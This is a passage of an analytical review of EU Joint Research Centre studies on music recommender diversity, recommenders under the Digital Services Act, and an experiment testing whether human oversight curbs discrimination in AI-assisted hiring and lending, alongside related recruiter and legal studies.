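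The effect on attitudes was much weaker. Across both groups, openness to electronic music rose slightly during the four weeks, but a month later the increase was no longer statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in openness or in a test of implicit attitudes, so the abstract's claim that diversity increased openness is too strong. The experiment also varied genre, not the gender of the artists, and participants received no information about the artists. Participants thought of electronic musicians as mostly men, and the study can't show whether recommending more women would change that.

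Porcaro and Gómez had JRC affiliations by then, and HUMAINT partly supported this experiment, the 2023 paper, and a later interview study that Porcaro carried out while at the JRC. For that study, *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), Porcaro and Monaldi interviewed 21 Italian listeners, who readily contrasted Italian music with English-language music but discussed gender only in general terms. The authors conclude that platforms cannot rely on user feedback to reveal gender disparities and may need to audit their recommenders. They present their findings as hypotheses because their method interprets the words people use and does not measure opinions. They also warn that the small sample may not represent Italian listeners in general. Their opening question mentioned the Italian music scene but not gender, which may have steered the answers.

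### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

Recent JRC work on recommenders is closely tied to the Digital Services Act. In *Recommender systems research under the EU’s Digital Services Act and AI Act*, Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2024) discussed the two laws with recommender researchers at a workshop in Bari. Vinagre, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on diversity, is also on the research team of ECAT, which supports enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

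The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2025) reports that its scientists won a best paper award at the 2025 RecSys conference in Prague. Its account of the week also mentions algorithmic fairness in diffusion-based models, which learn to recover data from noise. Vinagre and a colleague led a tutorial on Article 40 of the Act, which covers researchers' access to platform data, and participants practised drafting requests to very large platforms. Such access could fill a gap in the Last.fm study by letting researchers examine what a service actually recommends. It would apply to a music service only if the Commission had designated that service as a very large platform.

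No known enforcement case has drawn on the music studies. The 2018 and 2020 studies appeared before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but that alone does not show that they influenced it. Porcaro and colleagues cited the Act in 2023 as a reason to monitor recommenders for unfair outcomes, so the documented influence is that of the law on the research.

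## Does human oversight stop an AI system from discriminating?

In 2020, Miron and colleagues asked for more research on how people and algorithms make decisions together. The JRC's EU Policy Lab, with support from ECAT, ran a large experiment on that question in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the results at an AI conference in 2024, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and published the full JRC report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (JRC139127), in 2025.

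Oversight can fail because people rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias, the over-reliance that the AI Act warns of, can lead overseers to accept a system's discriminatory advice. If the overseers themselves discriminate, algorithm aversion may lead them to reject the system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

### The experiment

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the role of job and loan applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. As loan applicants, they played a trust game in which they decided how much to return if a lender gave them 100 points and the loan grew to 300. They could keep everything, but returned 108 points on average.

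The team then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict who would be in the top 30% on each task. For both hiring and lending, a "generic" model used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A "fair" model used the same information except gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

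That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. They first stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Each then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Professionals with an AI also saw its grades, from "− −" to "+ +", for each applicant overall and for each characteristic. They could ignore the grades.

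The applicants were real participants from the first stage, and the choices had small financial consequences. The hiring professionals earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums, and the lenders received what their borrower had decided to repay.

### How the professionals chose

Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, although the team had predicted in a preregistered plan that they would. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite being told that one of them could lead them to discriminate.

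Having an AI did not improve their results either:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: correct sums, applicants chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums, applicants the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, applicants chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid, applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

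The professionals would have earned more by following the AI, but the gain may be smaller than the table shows. The models made predictions about the same 528 people they were trained on, and the team kept no separate test set. It relied on cross-validation, the same rotation of training and test data as in the Catalan study, and acknowledges that this may overstate performance on new people. The generic models' six inputs allow well over a thousand combinations, so a model trained on all 528 people could partly memorise them. The reported accuracy, about 91% for the generic models and 85% for the fair ones, may also be too high for this reason. For comparison, always answering "no" would have been right about 70% of the time.

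Without AI, the professionals favoured women. One of the regressions in the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues gives the probability of choosing the first applicant in a pair as

P(first chosen) = 0.50 + 0.042 W − 0.028 I − 0.035 D + other differences

W is 1 if only the first applicant is a woman, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The variables I and D are defined in the same way, I for Italians and D for applicants from a country other than the professional's own. Professionals chose the woman in an otherwise equal pair about 54% of the time. A professional in Germany would choose an Italian over an otherwise equal German about 44% of the time, and a professional in Italy about 51%, so the preference for Germans came mostly from professionals in Germany.

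Across the report's four regressions, the coefficient for women ranges from 4.2 to 4.5 percentage points. The coefficient for Italians ranges from −2.4 to −3.2 points and is statistically significant in only two of the four.

People's choices favored women, although 51% had stated a preference for men. That stated preference was strongest in human resources, yet the advantage for women must have come from the hiring professionals, because the bankers showed no gender bias in their choices.

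With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but professionals in Germany continued to disfavour Italians. According to the conference paper and the full report's summary, the generic AI led professionals to disfavour both women and Italians. The report's detailed results show a reversal against women among male professionals, but only a smaller disadvantage for men in the whole group. The effect on nationality was clearer, and larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians without AI. The report presents the effects with AI only in charts, so their size can't be compared exactly with the 4.2 points above.

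The instructions may partly explain how AI advice could remove a gender gap even though most people ignored it. Only the two groups with AI read an explanation of how relying on it might or might not lead them to discriminate by gender or nationality. That reminder could have changed their choices regardless of the grades they saw.

### Did people override the AI in order to discriminate?

People who had stated a preference for women or for Italians were more likely to choose them, but this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude in the conference paper that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants who matched their own preferences. Their data don't establish this, because people who ignored the fair AI's grades and chose as usual would produce the same pattern.

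The team also wanted to test an argument by T. A. Khan that accurate, unbiased advice can make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man 6, and a manager hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. With perfect advice, the manager sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the manager may misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If this happened often, preferences would predict choices more strongly with AI than without, but their influence was equal in both cases.

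The evidence is stronger that people can bring bias into the use of a fair system. The fair AI had no information on nationality, yet nationality still affected the final choices in Germany.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people reduce the bias of an unfair system. It compares professionals with and without AI, but the results don't include how many women or Italians the generic AI would have chosen on its own. If the AI had made the decisions, the applicant with the higher grade would have won every time, instead of 55% of the time. The professionals probably blocked much of the AI's bias by ignoring most of its advice, including the useful part. The abstracts' statement, "Human oversight does not prevent discrimination", is true of the final choices, but it doesn't mean that the overseers made no difference.

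### How fair was the "fair" AI?

"Fair" meant only that the model did not use gender or nationality. The team had first tried to reweight the training data, but could not protect both attributes at once. Leaving them out is weak protection against discrimination, because other information can stand in for them, as it did in the Catalan data. The fair hiring model also slightly favoured applicants aged 18 to 34, although EU law protects people from age discrimination at work. The professionals could still see each applicant's gender and nationality, and could use them in their decisions.

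The warning about the generic AI was also unusually direct. Few employers would tell a recruiter that relying on the software may lead to discrimination. The warning made very little difference, which suggests that a brief warning in a user manual would not achieve much. However, people choosing between strangers for a few euros may take less care than they would at work.

### Interviews and workshops

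The team then interviewed 13 of the professionals. The report is inconsistent about who they were. One table lists four Germans, all in human resources, and the next lists five, all in banking. Most interviewees liked using AI to process data but trusted it less to guide decisions, and least to judge qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They wanted to know how their decisions had turned out and when they should override a recommendation.

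Several interviewees put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people", one of them said. Gaudeul and colleagues base their first main finding on such remarks: overseers go along with discrimination if it serves the organisation's norms and objectives. This is plausible, but it depends on the interviews, because participants in the experiment had no employer to please and earned the money for themselves.

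Interviewees also believed that they could weigh connections between an applicant's characteristics and that the AI scored each characteristic separately. The experiment's display of the grades encouraged this belief, because the software that explained each recommendation showed it as a list of separate pluses and minuses. The AI was a random forest, though, which can take account of combinations. Gaudeul and colleagues note that the opposite of what interviewees believed may be true, since people tend to simply add up separate factors.

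At a one-day workshop, fourteen experts from fields including AI, ethics and design questioned whether leaving out sensitive attributes makes a system fair. They suggested that people and AI systems should check and challenge each other, and saw fairness as something to monitor continuously. In June 2024, eight policymakers from the European Commission discussed the results and proposed new guidelines, training, and ways to monitor AI systems. Neither the workshops nor the experiment tested these ideas.

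### Recruiters at Jobindex

A study of real recruitment gives a more favourable picture of oversight. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer, between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI system recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could look through this list before searching the CV database themselves, or skip it.

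The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. This disparity ratio is below 1 when women are under-represented.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, found on the AI's list | 0.791 |
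| – of these, found in the recruiters' own searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest lists. That is less certain than it looks, because recruiters decided for themselves when to use the AI, often according to the difficulty and industry of the job. The AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed from the start, by nearly as much as the 0.041 between 0.813 and 0.854. (The paper's text gives that last difference as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.)

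A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. In vacancies where recruiters looked at the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.710 for its top recommendations to 0.791 for the people the recruiters contacted from it. Human review reduced the bias against women in these vacancies but did not remove it.

Jobindex, unlike the JRC experiment, hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender, which may explain much of this, because recruiters had little opportunity to act on a preference for men or women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. Jobindex recruiters could also search for other candidates, while the JRC's professionals had to choose one of two.

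The ratios compare contacts with all available CVs, including those of people unsuited to the job, so they partly reflect which occupations were hiring. Jobindex also does not know who was eventually hired.

### The legal case for oversight

Human oversight may have value even where it does little to reduce bias. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three ways oversight could serve fairness. Overseers may correct biased output. They also give victims someone to hold responsible, since an AI system cannot be legally liable. And they can respond to circumstances the system does not take into account, such as a bereavement that caused an employee to miss deadlines.

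The JRC experiment is mainly relevant to the first of these. It could not test the third, because the team deliberately gave the models no information that the professionals lacked, and the professionals had no extra information either. Interviewees thought they added most value by judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do.

Corrêa and colleagues argue that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. It leaves the choice of technical oversight measures largely to the provider, who may know little about where a system will be used. It does not require organisations to give overseers enough time. It treats explanations as helpful, although people may take the mere presence of one as a sign that a system is competent. The only psychological effect it mentions is automation bias, whereas the professionals the JRC studied mostly made the opposite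 error of disregarding advice.

They propose that providers and users of a system cooperate before its first use, and that organisations set out when overseers should step in and how long they should have. An employer could also have recruiters assess applicants themselves before seeing the AI's output. The JRC experiment did not test this, since its participants saw the grades and the applicants together.

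### From recommendations to rules

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidance on when to override an AI system, training on bias, and feedback that shows overseers their own performance and biases. Overseers should have to explain their overrides, and organisations should review them for patterns that favour one group. Besides testing the AI beforehand, organisations should monitor the final decisions.

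The experiment best supports monitoring final decisions. A test of the fair AI alone would have missed the bias against Italians in Germany, because it arose only when people made the choice. The case for training and override guidance is weaker because it comes from the interviews and workshops, and the experiment didn't test either measure.

The study appeared after the EU adopted the AI Act, so it cannot be a source for the Act's oversight requirement, but it may influence how that requirement works in practice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that the team aims "to inform future standards and guidelines". A European Commission project page describes the broader aim of finding out whether the misuse of AI calls for "hard" interventions that restrict badly intentioned users or "soft" ones that help well-intentioned users.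 Poland's data protection authority, UODO, shared the JRC's article in its bulletin, which shows that the regulator noticed the study but does not show that any rule changed because of it.

When Corrêa and colleagues wrote in 2025, the Commission's guidelines and the European standards that would detail the oversight requirement had not yet been published. The International Organization for Standardization was also working on guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. By October 2026, the only harmonised European standard published was on quality management, so no harmonised standard on oversight or bias could have adopted the JRC's recommendations. It is unclear whether the draft standards, the Commission's guidance or the JRC's own analyses of AI standards have drawn on the experiment.
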